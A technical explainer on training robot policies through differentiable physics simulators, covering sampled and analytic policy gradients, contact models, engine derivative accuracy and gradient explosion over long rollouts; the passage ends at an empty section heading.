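# Training policies through differentiable simulators: exploding gradients, contact and simulator exploitation

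## Policies, simulators and two ways to estimate a gradient

Engineers train many robot controllers in simulation, where a fall uses only computing time. A simulator is a program that takes the current state of a physical system and a command to its motors, and computes the state a moment later. Most training methods use only that output. The training program varies the controller's commands at random, scores the results, and shifts the controller towards the variations that scored well. A differentiable simulator also computes derivatives, which measure how much the outcome would change for a small change in each command. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (Newbury, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a simulator that can calculate gradients through the entire duration of a simulation.

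Researchers studying this technique often ask when derivatives produce better controllers than trial and error does, and how controllers come to rely on the simulator's errors and therefore score well in simulation but fail elsewhere.

### States, actions and returns

At time step t the system has a state sₜ, a list of numbers such as the angles and velocities of a robot's joints. The controller responds with an action aₜ, for instance a torque for each motor. The simulator is a function g from state and action to the next state:

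sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ)

The rule that turns what the controller observes into an action is the policy, written π(s, θ). It is usually a neural network, and θ is the long list of its adjustable weights. A reward function r(sₜ, aₜ) scores each step, perhaps as forward speed minus a penalty for energy used. One simulated run of the policy is a rollout, and its horizon H is the number of steps it lasts. The return is the sum of the rewards over the rollout,

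R = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Training searches for weights that maximize the average return. The policy gradient is the rate at which the average return changes as each weight increases. A training program repeatedly estimates this gradient and moves the weights θ a small step along it.

### Why training adds noise

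Much of the randomness in that average is added deliberately. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to each action, so that aₜ = π(sₜ, θ) + wₜ, with each component of wₜ drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the weights θ instead. In both cases the objective becomes an average over many slightly different behaviours.

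This averaging also makes the objective smooth, an effect known as randomized smoothing. For example, a function that equals 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, where its slope is undefined. If we add normal noise w to x and average, we get the probability that x + w is at least zero, which rises in a smooth S-shaped curve. With σ = 0.1, the slope of this curve at x = 0 is about 4. *Randomized Smoothing SVRG for Large-scale Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2018) explains that averaging over noise convolves the function with the noise's probability density, and that a convolution is at least as smooth as the smoother of the two functions. Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2011) used this fact in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* to build optimisation procedures for non-smooth problems.

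In physical systems, noise averages away small bumps where an optimiser would get stuck, and it gives flat regions a slope because some perturbed rollouts land outside them. It also changes which solution is best. In one example from Suh and colleagues, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the throw that transfers the most momentum is right next to throws that miss the bar altogether. With noise, throws aimed that close to the edge sometimes miss, so the best aim on average is farther from the edge. However, the smoothed objective is not exactly the original one, and the gap between them widens as σ grows.

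### The sampled gradient

The sampled gradient needs only returns. It is simplest with a single number x and an objective F(x), the average of f(x + w). Draw a value of w, measure f(x + w), and compute

(f(x + w) − b) · w / σ²

where b is a fixed number called the baseline. If an upward nudge gave a result above the baseline, the estimate is positive and says to increase x. Any single estimate may be far off, but the average over many draws is exactly the slope of F.

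*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) derives the general form. If y = x + w has probability density p(y; x), then F(x) = ∫ f(y) p(y; x) dy. Here x appears only in p, so only p has to be differentiated. Since dp/dx = p · d(log p)/dx, the slope of F is the average of f(y) · d(log p)/dx under p. For normal noise d(log p)/dx = w/σ², which gives the formula above. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change this average because w averages to zero. The derivation doesn't require f to have a derivative, or require anyone to know how f is computed.

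For a whole rollout with noisy actions, the estimate becomes

(1/σ²) · (R − b) · Σₜ (∂π(sₜ, θ)/∂θ)ᵀ wₜ

The sum converts the random changes in the actions into a direction in weight space, and the return determines how far to move along that direction and whether to move forwards or backwards. Suh and colleagues use the return of a noise-free rollout as the baseline. Researchers also call this estimate the zeroth-order, score-function or REINFORCE gradient.

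### The analytic gradient

To compute the analytic gradient, we draw the noise w and hold it fixed. Then f(x + w) is a function of x alone, with derivative f′(x + w), and the average of these derivatives over many draws is again the slope of F. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves this identity for functions that have kinks and no overall limit on their steepness. The identity fails for functions that jump, which makes collisions and friction a special problem.

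For a rollout, the derivative comes from the chain rule. Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, writes it as a pair of linked recursions. In the notation used here, with additive noise of fixed size, they are

daₜ/dθ = ∂π/∂θ + (∂π/∂s)(dsₜ/dθ)

dsₜ₊₁/dθ = (∂g/∂s)(dsₜ/dθ) + (∂g/∂a)(daₜ/dθ)

starting from ds₀/dθ = 0. A change in a weight alters each action directly. It also alters the action indirectly, because earlier changes have already moved the state to which the policy responds. The matrices ∂g/∂s and ∂g/∂a are the simulator's Jacobians, and they are what a differentiable simulator adds. The gradient of the return follows by summing over the steps:

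dR/dθ = Σₜ γᵗ [(∂r/∂s)(dsₜ/dθ) + (∂r/∂a)(daₜ/dθ)]

The analytic gradient is also called the first-order, pathwise or reparameterization gradient. Software normally computes it from the last step back to the first, a procedure called backpropagation through time. Each additional step multiplies in another Jacobian, so the gradient can explode over long rollouts.

### An example by hand

Take f(x) = x² at x = 1, with σ = 0.1. The smoothed objective is F(x) = x² + σ², whose slope at x = 1 is 2. Let w = σz, where z is a standard normal variable. The averages of z², z⁴ and z⁶ are 1, 3 and 15, and all odd powers average to zero.

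The analytic estimate from one draw is

2(1 + w) = 2 + 2σz

Its average is 2 and its variance is 4σ² = 0.04.

The sampled estimate with baseline f(1) = 1 is

((1 + w)² − 1) · w/σ² = (2w² + w³)/σ² = 2z² + σz³

Its average is also 2. The average of its square is 4·3 + σ²·15 = 12.15, since the cross term contains z⁵ and averages to zero. Subtracting the squared mean, 4, leaves a variance of 8.15.

Both estimators are correct on average, but their estimates from a single draw can differ widely. With w = 0.02, the analytic estimate is 2.04 and the sampled estimate is 0.08. With w = −0.2, they are 1.6 and 7.2. Sampling needs about 204 draws to match the accuracy of one analytic draw. Without the baseline, the sampled estimate would be much noisier, because it would gain a term z/σ that raises its variance to 114.15.

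This ranking depends on the function. Mohamed and colleagues computed the variances for several simple functions and found that the analytic gradient had lower variance than the uncorrected sampled one on quadratics. On exp(−kx²) and cos(kx), however, its variance grew as k increased and the curves sharpened, and in places it exceeded that of the sampled gradient.

### How the variance grows

The gap widens with more than one quantity to adjust. If we replace x² with the sum of ten squares, each at x = 1 with its own independent noise, the analytic estimate of any one slope still has variance 0.04, because the other nine terms drop out on differentiation. The sampled estimate multiplies the noise in one coordinate by the change in the whole sum, most of which comes from the other nine, so its variance rises from 8.15 to about 45.7. Longer rollouts and robots with more motors add perturbations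 in the same way, and the sampled estimate multiplies each perturbation by a single return that depends on all of them.

Suh and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Suppose that the return never exceeds B in size, and that the policy's derivative with respect to its weights never exceeds C. Then the average of N sampled gradients has variance at most

(B²C²/N) · Hn/σ²

where H is the horizon and n the number of noise components added to each action. The proof is short. Noise at different steps is independent, so the products of noise from two different steps average to zero and only the squares remain. There are H of them, each averaging nσ², and the factor 1/σ² in the estimator, once squared, turns Hnσ² into Hn/σ². For a robot with 20 motors and a rollout of 1,000 steps, Hn is 20,000.

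This bound does not include the simulator's Jacobians, because the estimator never uses them. A stiffer spring or a harder floor affects the bound only by changing the size of the return. The size of the return can also depend on the horizon. If each reward is at most 1 and there is no discounting, B can be as large as H, and the bound then grows with the cube of the horizon. A good baseline keeps the actual variance well below the bound. Lowering σ brings the smoothed objective closer to the original but raises the bound.

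Mohamed and colleagues report that the variance of the analytic gradient has a bound that depends on the square of the function's greatest steepness, but not on the number of parameters. This is the main reason to use derivatives, because in a smooth system of moderate steepness, a few rollouts can give a usable direction for thousands of weights at once. But the relevant steepness is that of the whole return, which includes the product of all the Jacobians along the rollout, so the advantage can disappear entirely in a stiff or chaotic system. Each analytic sample also takes more computation, because the program has to differentiate the rollout as well as run it.

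### PPO, the usual competitor

In practice the method to beat is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. PPO runs the current policy in parallel copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps. It then uses a critic, a learned estimate of the future return from a given state, to assign each action an advantage A, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. The underlying gradient is the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · A, which is the sampled gradient with the critic as the baseline.

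PPO's own contribution is a safe way to make several updates from one batch of rollouts. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip restricts ρ to the stated range. With ε = 0.2, the objective offers no further gain for making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39.

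Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, still describe PPO as the dominant method for dynamic robot skills that involve contact. They say this is because it handles abrupt changes in the physics well, but note that training with such methods often takes billions of simulated interactions.

Both estimators are much older than PPO. According to Mohamed and colleagues, several groups derived the sampled gradient in the 1960s, and Williams brought it into reinforcement learning as REINFORCE in 1992. Ho and Cao developed the analytic gradient for operations research in 1983, and machine learning took it up widely around 2014 as the "reparameterization trick". Newbury and colleagues trace general-purpose differentiable simulators to 2019 work by Degrave and colleagues. In September 2026, Aditya and colleagues reported the first policy to be trained in a differentiable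 simulator and then run on a real humanoid robot without further training.

### Hand-written and learned simulators

The function g can be a hand-written physics engine, in which programmers encode the equations of motion, a model of contact between bodies, and a numerical method for advancing time. It can also be a learned model, or world model, which is a neural network trained on recorded data to predict the next state. Neural networks are differentiable, so a learned model supplies Jacobians without special engineering. However, it isn't constrained to obey the laws of physics, and Newbury and colleagues exclude such networks from their review for that reason. DreamerV3, which Deng cites as an example, trains a world model and backpropagates policy gradients through rollouts the model generates.

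Hand-written simulators eliminate model bias, an advantage Deng cites, only if the policy will finally run in the same simulator. A physics engine is also an approximation, and its designers sometimes make it less accurate to obtain better derivatives. Aditya and colleagues point out that softened contact gives smooth gradients but lets bodies sink into one another, and that the resulting interactions do not transfer to hardware. Onoda and colleagues stress that an "unbiased" gradient estimator is unbiased for the objective inside the simulation. An accurate gradient leads the policy towards whatever the simulator rewards, including behaviour that only the simulator's errors make possible.

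## Obtaining and checking the simulator's derivatives

Training a policy with analytic gradients requires the simulator's Jacobians. The four common ways to compute them differ greatly in how much time and memory they use. Most of the difficulty comes from contact between bodies, where a derivative can be exact for the simulator's code but have the wrong sign for the physical system.

### Four ways to compute a derivative

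The simplest way to obtain a simulator's derivatives is finite differences. We run the simulator with one input raised by a small amount ε, run it again with that input lowered by ε, and divide the difference between the outputs by 2ε. This works on any simulator and needs almost no extra memory, but a gradient with respect to 1,000 inputs takes 2,000 runs. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers also magnifies rounding errors. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) reports that finite differences work well in practice for fewer than about ten parameters.

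Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each elementary operation in the simulator's code, such as an addition or a sine. Forward mode calculates the derivatives alongside the simulation, and the computation it needs grows with the number of inputs. Reverse mode, which backpropagation through time uses, stores the simulation's intermediate values for a backward pass. The computation it needs hardly depends on the number of inputs, so it suits a policy with many weights and a single return. *DiffTaichi* (Hu, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) introduced a programming language for simulators that generates the backward code automatically. Its simulation of a soft body of 6,400 particles took 0.11 ms forwards and 0.15 ms backwards, and a version in the machine-learning library TensorFlow took 188 times as long overall.

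Reverse mode needs memory in proportion to the number of time steps. Checkpointing reduces this. For example, the program can store only every 32nd state of a 1,024-step rollout and recompute each stretch of 32 steps when the backward pass reaches it. It then holds about 64 states at a time instead of 1,024, but has to do roughly one extra forward simulation.

Contact forces cause a further problem, because most engines find them with an iterative solver. Automatic differentiation would go back through every iteration, which is slow and sometimes numerically unstable. Implicit differentiation avoids this. If the solver returns a y that satisfies F(y, x) = 0, then

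dy/dx = −(∂F/∂y)⁻¹ ∂F/∂x

This formula uses only the solution, not the steps the solver took to reach it, but it assumes that the solver has converged. Zhong, Han and Brikis (2022) warn in *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* that the formula may be invalid for a popular family of contact solvers that stop before the equations are satisfied.

Finally, programmers can derive the whole backward pass, called an adjoint, by hand, one stage of the simulator at a time. For a single output L, the adjoint solves the linear system (∂F/∂y)ᵀz = ∂L/∂y once and obtains the derivative with respect to every input as −zᵀ ∂F/∂x. The derivation is laborious, but the resulting code can be very fast. Werling, Omens and colleagues (2021) derived the Jacobians of their engine, Nimble, by hand in *Fast and Feature-Complete Differentiable Physics for Articulated Rigid Bodies with Contact*. Computing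 these for one time step of the Atlas humanoid robot took 16.1 ms on a single processor core, against 737 ms by finite differences. The speed-up was 46-fold for Atlas, which has 33 degrees of freedom, but 9-fold for a smaller robot with 9.

### The bouncing ball

Hu and colleagues used a bouncing ball to show how a correct program can produce a wrong derivative. Suppose a ball starts at height q, moves down at 1 metre per second without gravity, and bounces off the ground without losing speed. After one second its height is 1 − q. A ball that starts higher hits the ground later and has less time to rise, so the derivative of the final height with respect to the starting height is −1.

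Now we simulate the same ball in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step, the program reverses the velocity if the ball is below ground, and then moves the ball by 0.1 metres.

| Starting height | Exact final height | Simulated final height |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

If the ball takes m steps down, it takes 10 − m steps up, and its final height is q − 0.1m + 0.1(10 − m). Starting from either 0.52 or 0.58, it takes six steps down, so raising the start by 0.06 raises the final height by 0.06. Starting from 0.62, it takes a seventh step down, and the final height drops. A plot of the simulated final height against the starting height q is a sawtooth that falls overall, although every tooth slopes upwards. Automatic differentiation treats m as a constant and returns a derivative of +1 everywhere. Smaller time steps shrink the teeth and make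 the final height more accurate, but each tooth still has slope +1.

The remedy is to compute the time of impact within the step. If the ball is at height x with velocity v, it reaches the ground after a time τ = −x/v. With a step of length h and a velocity v′ after the bounce, its new position is

x + τv + (h − τ)v′

Since τ depends on x, the derivative is 1 − 1 + v′/v, which is −1 for a perfect bounce and −e for a bounce that keeps a fraction e of the speed. The formula breaks down as v approaches zero, so Hu and colleagues apply the correction only above a minimum speed. The derivative also does not exist where a slight rotation of a falling box changes which corner lands first, because the final position then jumps.

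Zhong and colleagues ran this test on several implementations with a time step of 1/480 second. The three that computed the time of impact returned −1, and the two comparable ones without it returned +1. Without the correction, the derivative with respect to the initial velocity had the right sign but only a tenth of the right size. In a second task, throwing a ball at a target, gradient descent without the correction settled on a throw in the opposite horizontal direction.

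The correction barely alters the simulated motion. Hu and colleagues found that a robot controller trained with the correction also worked in a simulator without it. However, *Improving Gradient Computation for Differentiable Physics Simulation with Contacts* (2023) argues that correcting the position is not enough when the direction of the contact surface changes during optimisation.

### Complementarity constraints

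Nimble treats contact as perfectly hard. For each contact point it looks for an impulse f and a separation velocity v that satisfy

f ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, f · v = 0, with v = Af + b

Here b is the separation velocity the bodies would have without a contact impulse, and A measures how strongly an impulse changes it. The ground can push but not pull, and it pushes only if the bodies aren't separating. For a single contact, the impulse is f = max(0, −b/A).

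The derivative of f with respect to b is therefore −1/A when the ground is pushing and 0 when the bodies are separating. Each value describes how f changes if the contact stays in its present state. At b = 0 the derivative is undefined, and Werling and colleagues choose one of the two values, noting that this case is rare in practice.

A correct derivative can still leave an optimiser stuck. Suppose a motor should lift a disc resting on the ground. A slightly larger upward force only reduces the ground's push by the same amount, so the disc doesn't move and the derivative is zero. That derivative doesn't show that a much larger force would lift the disc. Nimble can recompute the gradient with some contacts relabelled as separating or pushing, and use whichever gradient is larger. This often lets the optimiser make progress again, although the relabelled gradient is no longer the derivative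 of the step that the engine simulated.

*Dojo* (2022) describes an engine that smooths the hard constraint by solving f · v = κ for a small positive κ. In the single-contact case this gives

f = (−b + √(b² + 4Aκ)) / 2A

The kink at b = 0 becomes a smooth bend with slope −1/(2A), halfway between the two hard-contact values. The parameter κ measures how soft the contact is. Dojo's solver lowers κ step by step towards hard contact, and Dojo then computes the gradient by implicit differentiation at a chosen κ. In Dojo's own comparison, randomized smoothing with 500 samples gave noisier derivatives and took many times as much computation. According to Paulus and colleagues, Dojo doesn't support parallel computation, which limits its use for training policies.

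### Springs, soft constraints and fixed time steps

A penalty model lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a stiff, damped spring. For a ball of unit mass at height q with velocity v, the acceleration is −kq − cv when q is below zero, and zero otherwise, where k is the spring's stiffness and c its damping. The derivative describes how the force changes as the spring compresses. In this simple version, the damping term switches on abruptly at first touch, so the derivative is undefined there.

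MuJoCo, the engine that Paulus and colleagues call the de facto standard in robotics, uses a refined form of this idea. At each step it finds the acceleration a that minimises

½(a − a₀)ᵀM(a − a₀) + Σₑ sₑ(Jₑa − rₑ)

The first term, weighted by the mass matrix M, keeps a close to a₀, the acceleration without contact. Each constraint e adds a penalty sₑ if its acceleration Jₑa falls short of a target rₑ, which follows a damped spring. The impedance, a setting between 0 and 1, controls how hard the constraint is. If the impedance starts from 0 at first touch, the contact force grows smoothly from zero. Implicit differentiation of the minimum gives a well-defined derivative as long as the same constraints stay active, but the derivative jumps when one switches on or off.

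Springs introduce their own error because the program advances time in fixed steps. An undamped spring with stiffness k = 1,000,000 reverses the velocity of a unit mass in π/√k seconds, or about 3 ms. With MuJoCo's default step of 2 ms, the program evaluates such a collision only once or twice, and the rebound depends on where the ball was at the last step before contact. Paulus and colleagues threw simple shapes at a plane in MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and differentiated the throw distance with respect to the initial velocity. With stiff contact, the distance oscillated rapidly as the velocity changed, and the gradient fluctuated wildly. The error grew with stiffness, impact speed and step length.

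Smaller steps fix this error, unlike the one in the bouncing ball with an instant bounce, because the spring force is a smooth function that the program can resolve. But small steps throughout a rollout are slow and use a lot of memory. The DiffMJX software therefore adapts the step size. It computes each step with two integration formulas of different accuracy and uses the difference between the results to estimate the error. If the estimate is too large, it rejects the step and tries a shorter one. On a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude with the same amount of computation. DiffMJX also smooths MuJoCo's collision code, where abrupt case distinctions, such as whether a cylinder is parallel to the floor, caused further errors.

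Adaptive steps become very slow when bodies overlap deeply. When DiffMJX was used to estimate the size of a real 10 cm cube from recordings of 550 tosses, runs that started from a guess of 14 cm had to be aborted because the overlap produced enormous forces. From better starting guesses, DiffMJX estimated the size more accurately than fixed steps did.

DiffMJX also addresses the zero gradient between bodies that don't touch. It simulates the true motion but computes a surrogate gradient, as if small contact forces acted at a distance. It was tested in a planner that repeatedly optimises the next 256 actions, without training a policy. In one task, two simulated arms had to deflect a flying ball with a racket and catch it. The ball initially missed both hands, and the planner solved the task only with the artificial forces. In another task, swapping two balls within one hand, planning by gradient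 took 2.9 hours on a consumer graphics card, plus over two hours of compilation. Planning with 1,024 random samples took 35 minutes but didn't reliably succeed.

### Sigmoid-smoothed contact

Schwarke and colleagues, whose contact model Aditya and colleagues use for their humanoid, begin with contact impulses and multiply them by a smooth function of the penetration depth d:

s(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−κd))

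With κ = 1,000 per metre, the factor is 0.5 when two surfaces just touch, about 0.007 when they are 5 mm apart, and 0.993 when they overlap by 5 mm. The simulator therefore applies a small force to a foot before it lands, and the gradient contains information about a contact that has not yet happened.

For any finite κ, this factor has a derivative everywhere, with a maximum of κ/4 at d = 0. That derivative describes the softened system, in which a robot can push against ground it isn't touching. A policy can learn to rely on this. A larger κ brings the model closer to hard contact but makes the derivative steeper and more sensitive to the exact moment of landing.

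### NablaEngine

Of the engines discussed here, NablaEngine, from *VMimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026), has the most thoroughly tested derivatives of a full humanoid simulation. It reproduces MuJoCo's physics for only one robot, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, and covers all 502 pairs of parts that can collide. Because the robot never changes, the compiler can fix the layout of joints and contacts in advance, and a small group of processor threads can hold one simulated robot in fast memory.

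The backward pass is a hand-derived adjoint. During the forward pass, the engine records 23.6 kB per robot for each 20 ms control step, or 96.5 MB for 4,096 robots. The adjoint then goes through the four physics substeps in reverse. It differentiates the contact solution implicitly and assumes that the set of active contacts doesn't change.

On one high-end graphics card, a control step for 4,096 robots takes 1.23 ms, or 1.78 ms with its gradient. MuJoCo Warp, another GPU version of the same physics, takes 6.17 ms for the step and 20.98 ms with the gradient when users add an unofficial adjoint.

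The paper tests the accuracy of its gradients by comparing them with finite differences of the original MuJoCo in double precision. The median relative error was 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ for positions, 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for velocities and 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ for actions. Separate tests for states with self-contact, joints at their limits and motors at maximum force gave similar results. The tests exclude states in which a contact appears or disappears during the step, because no derivative exists at the switch. Both the gradients and the finite differences use the same 5 ms substeps, so the comparison can't reveal the kind of time-step error that Paulus and colleagues found.

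The exact derivative grows without limit near two geometric configurations. When the centre lines of two rounded parts, such as the feet, almost coincide, a tiny movement can swing the contact direction right round. When two capsule-shaped parts are almost parallel, a tiny rotation can shift the contact point from one end to the other. In constructed examples with crossed feet, a single control step multiplied the gradient by up to 3.6 × 10⁸. By default, NablaEngine freezes the terms responsible when the centre lines are less than 1 mm apart or the capsules are within about 2 degrees of parallel, which reduced the largest factor in these examples to 109. This approximation seems harmless. In Lu and Chen's training runs, which also clipped extreme gradients, policies scored 0.869 with the default rules and 0.867 with the exact derivative after 1.5 hours.

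### Which engines offer usable derivatives

Lu and Chen, who develop a competing engine, also surveyed other engines in late 2026. They tested mainly on the G1, so their figures may not carry over to simpler robots. Zhong and colleagues' results for Brax and Warp date from 2022, and both projects may have changed since.

| Engine | Source of derivatives | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Brax | Automatic differentiation in the Python library JAX | In 2022, wrong position derivative for the bouncing ball in both contact modes (+1 and about 0) |
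| Warp | Generates backward code for simulators that users write in it | Quality depends on the contact model; the 2022 example code gave −1.57 and 0 for the ball |
| MJX | Automatic differentiation in JAX | Forward mode only on the G1; 255 ms per forward step for 4,096 robots; gradient errors under stiff contact |
| MuJoCo Warp | None in any release; an unofficial adjoint awaited review in October 2026 | The adjoint needs a separate fix to be accurate |
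| Newton | Differentiable mode | Keeps the contact direction fixed |
| Genesis | Differentiable mode | Some collision operations have no gradient; median velocity error of 23% against MuJoCo |
| NablaEngine | Hand-derived adjoint | One robot, on flat ground |

The Genesis figure partly reflects different physics, because its forward simulation also differs from MuJoCo's by about 5%. The values for Brax and Warp are near zero because they use position-based contact, in which the engine moves an overlapping ball back to the surface. The ball's height after contact then no longer depends on its starting height. MJX isn't always limited to forward mode, since Paulus and colleagues backpropagated through their modified version.

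For a single humanoid, NablaEngine is the strongest option in this group. For other robots, MJX with adaptive steps has the best evidence, but it is slow. With any of these engines, the derivatives still need to be tested on the robot and contacts in question.

### Checking a derivative

The check should run in double precision, even if training will use single precision. Single-precision numbers have a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so with ε = 10⁻⁶ the finite difference can be off by several percent. In double precision, the corresponding error in the finite difference is around 10⁻¹⁰.

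It isn't necessary to perturb every input separately. We can choose a random direction u, compute the engine's gradient ∇L, and compare ∇L · u with

(L(x + εu) − L(x − εu)) / 2ε

Two runs then test all the inputs together, and repeating the test in a few more random directions makes it unlikely that an error goes unnoticed. Repeating the calculation with ε = 10⁻⁷ shows whether the finite difference is reliable. If the finite difference changes noticeably, the state is probably close to a kink or a jump.

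The first test uses free motion, with the robot in the air and no joint at its limit. The dynamics are smooth here, so a relative error much above 10⁻⁵ in double precision points to a mistake in the code.

The next test covers steady contact, with the feet pressed firmly on the ground or sliding and the same contacts active in both perturbed runs. It finds errors that tests in free motion miss. The unofficial adjoint for MuJoCo Warp originally had a median position error of 29%. A later fix accounted for motor force limits and for contacts the backward pass had skipped, which reduced the error to 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. With hard contact, some derivatives should be exactly zero, as for the disc on the ground.

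The last test is a rollout across an impact, where a tiny ε is not enough. In the bouncing-ball example, a finite difference that stays within one tooth of the sawtooth also returns +1, which agrees with the misleading gradient. We therefore need a second finite difference, with an ε several times larger than the distance the ball travels in one time step. A ball without gravity is convenient because we know the correct derivative is −1 for a perfect bounce, or −e if the ball keeps a fraction e of its speed. For more complicated bodies, Paulus and colleagues obtained their reference values from finite differences of a simulation with adaptive steps and an error tolerance of 10⁻¹².

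If the engine's gradient disagrees with the small-ε result at a state away from any switch, the code contains a mistake. If it agrees with the small-ε result but not with the large-ε one, the code is correct and the time-stepping causes the discrepancy. Halving the time step then helps to identify the cause. If contact is modelled with stiff springs, the discrepancy should shrink, and adaptive integration is a practical remedy. If contact is modelled as instantaneous bounces, the discrepancy will stay the same, and the engine needs a time-of-impact correction.

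## Testing whether gradients explode over long rollouts

Derivatives that are accurate at every step can still produce a useless policy gradient over a long rollout. Each step multiplies a small change by another Jacobian, so modest growth per step can compound into an enormous gradient. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulation, distinguishes correct gradients from useful ones and notes that derivative-free methods have outperformed methods using correct gradients on some problems.

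### A product of Jacobians

We can combine the two recursions for the analytic gradient into one:

dsₜ₊₁/dθ = Jₜ (dsₜ/dθ) + Bₜ

where

Jₜ = ∂g/∂s + (∂g/∂a)(∂π/∂s) and Bₜ = (∂g/∂a)(∂π/∂θ)

Jₜ describes how a small change in the state carries over to the next step, including the policy's reaction to it. Bₜ is the direct effect of the weights through the action at step t. The initial state doesn't depend on the weights, so the first three steps give

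ds₁/dθ = B₀

ds₂/dθ = J₁B₀ + B₁

ds₃/dθ = J₂J₁B₀ + J₂B₁ + B₂

and after n steps

dsₙ/dθ = Σₜ Jₙ₋₁ Jₙ₋₂ ⋯ Jₜ₊₁ Bₜ

The effect of an early action therefore passes through nearly every Jacobian in the rollout. If each Jacobian were the number 1.1, the product of 200 of them would be about 1.9 × 10⁸. With 0.9, the product would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

If every Bₜ equals 1, a factor of 1.1 gives a sum of about 1.9 × 10⁹ after 200 steps, and the first ten actions contribute 61% of it. A factor of 0.9 gives a sum of about 10. The gradient as a whole doesn't vanish, but the early actions contribute almost nothing to it. That matters if an early action determines a late reward, as when a robot takes a run-up before a jump.

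Real Jacobians are matrices that change from step to step. If the matrix stayed the same, its largest eigenvalue would set the growth rate. For changing matrices, eigenvalues can mislead. For example, take

P = [0 4; 0 0] and Q = [0 0; 4 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. All eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, but the product PQ has an eigenvalue of 16, so a rollout that alternates between them can grow fourfold per step. It is safer to measure the product than to inspect individual Jacobians.

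### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run rate at which a tiny disturbance grows. After t steps, the disturbance is roughly e^(λt) times its original size. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, define λ as the limit of

(1/t) · log(size after t steps / initial size)

where the initial size first shrinks to zero and t then goes to infinity. A steady factor of 1.1 per step gives λ = log 1.1, or about 0.095.

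In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially although the states themselves stay within bounds. A standard example is

sₜ₊₁ = 4sₜ(1 − sₜ)

with s between 0 and 1. If we write the starting state as s₀ = sin²φ, the state after t steps is sin²(2ᵗφ). Each step doubles the number of waves in the plot of sₜ against φ, so λ = log 2. The waves never get taller, but their slopes reach 2ᵗ, which is about a billion after 30 steps.

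A positive exponent doesn't always mean chaos, because orderly motion can also be extremely sensitive to the starting state. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the policy multiplies the state by a constant θ at each step, the state is limited to between −1 and 1, and the cost per step is the distance from zero. With θ = 1.1 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, a rollout that starts exactly at zero stays there and has zero cost. A rollout that starts at one millionth reaches the limit after 145 steps, and its total discounted cost is about 26 out of a possible 100.

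In the same example, each step multiplies the sensitivity by e^λ and the weight of the reward by the discount factor γ, so later rewards contribute ever larger terms to the gradient if γe^λ is greater than 1. Wang and colleagues show that the return over an infinite horizon may then have no derivative. With γ = 0.99, this can happen once the sensitivity grows by more than about 1% per step. If the rollout is finite and the dynamics are differentiable, the derivative exists, although it may be too large to use.

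Rapid growth over a limited rollout doesn't prove chaos. Shu and colleagues found that repeated collisions with a wall amplified sensitivity in their test, but they caution that this doesn't establish chaos or a law for how the variance grows.

### A smooth average of enormous gradients

In the chaotic example above, suppose φ contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians. After ten steps, the derivative of the state with respect to φ can be as large as 1,024 in a single sample. But the noise now covers several complete waves, so the average state is almost exactly ½ whatever the central value of φ, and the slope of that average is practically zero. Both results are correct, because the large positive and negative slopes cancel in the full average. An estimate from a few samples doesn't include enough slopes for them to cancel.

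Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, illustrate this with a loss, a quantity to be minimised, that has a tunable ripple:

f(x) = 0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

The loss is a parabola, which is the useful overall shape, with a ripple whose frequency is set by w. Adding normal noise with σ = 0.3 to x and averaging the loss multiplies the height of the ripple by exp(−(w/π)²σ²/2). This factor is 0.011 at w = 10π and essentially zero at w = 100π, so the smoothed loss is almost a plain parabola.

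The analytic gradient differentiates f before averaging. The slope of the ripple is

0.1(w/π) cos(xw/π)

and the square of a cosine averages ½ over many waves, so the variance is about 0.005(w/π)². This gives 0.5 at w = 10π and 50 at w = 100π. The sampled gradient uses only values of f, and the ripple never changes these by more than 0.1. At x = 5, with the average loss as the baseline, the two estimators compare as follows:

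| Frequency w | Slope of the smoothed loss | Variance of the analytic gradient | Variance of the sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 10π | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 100π | 0.10 | 50 | 0.08 |

At w = 100π, estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 500,000 samples using analytic gradients, but only about 760 using sampled gradients. At w = π, about ten analytic samples are enough. In a chaotic system, each additional step acts like an increase in w.

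### Cart-pole, Ant and the double pendulum

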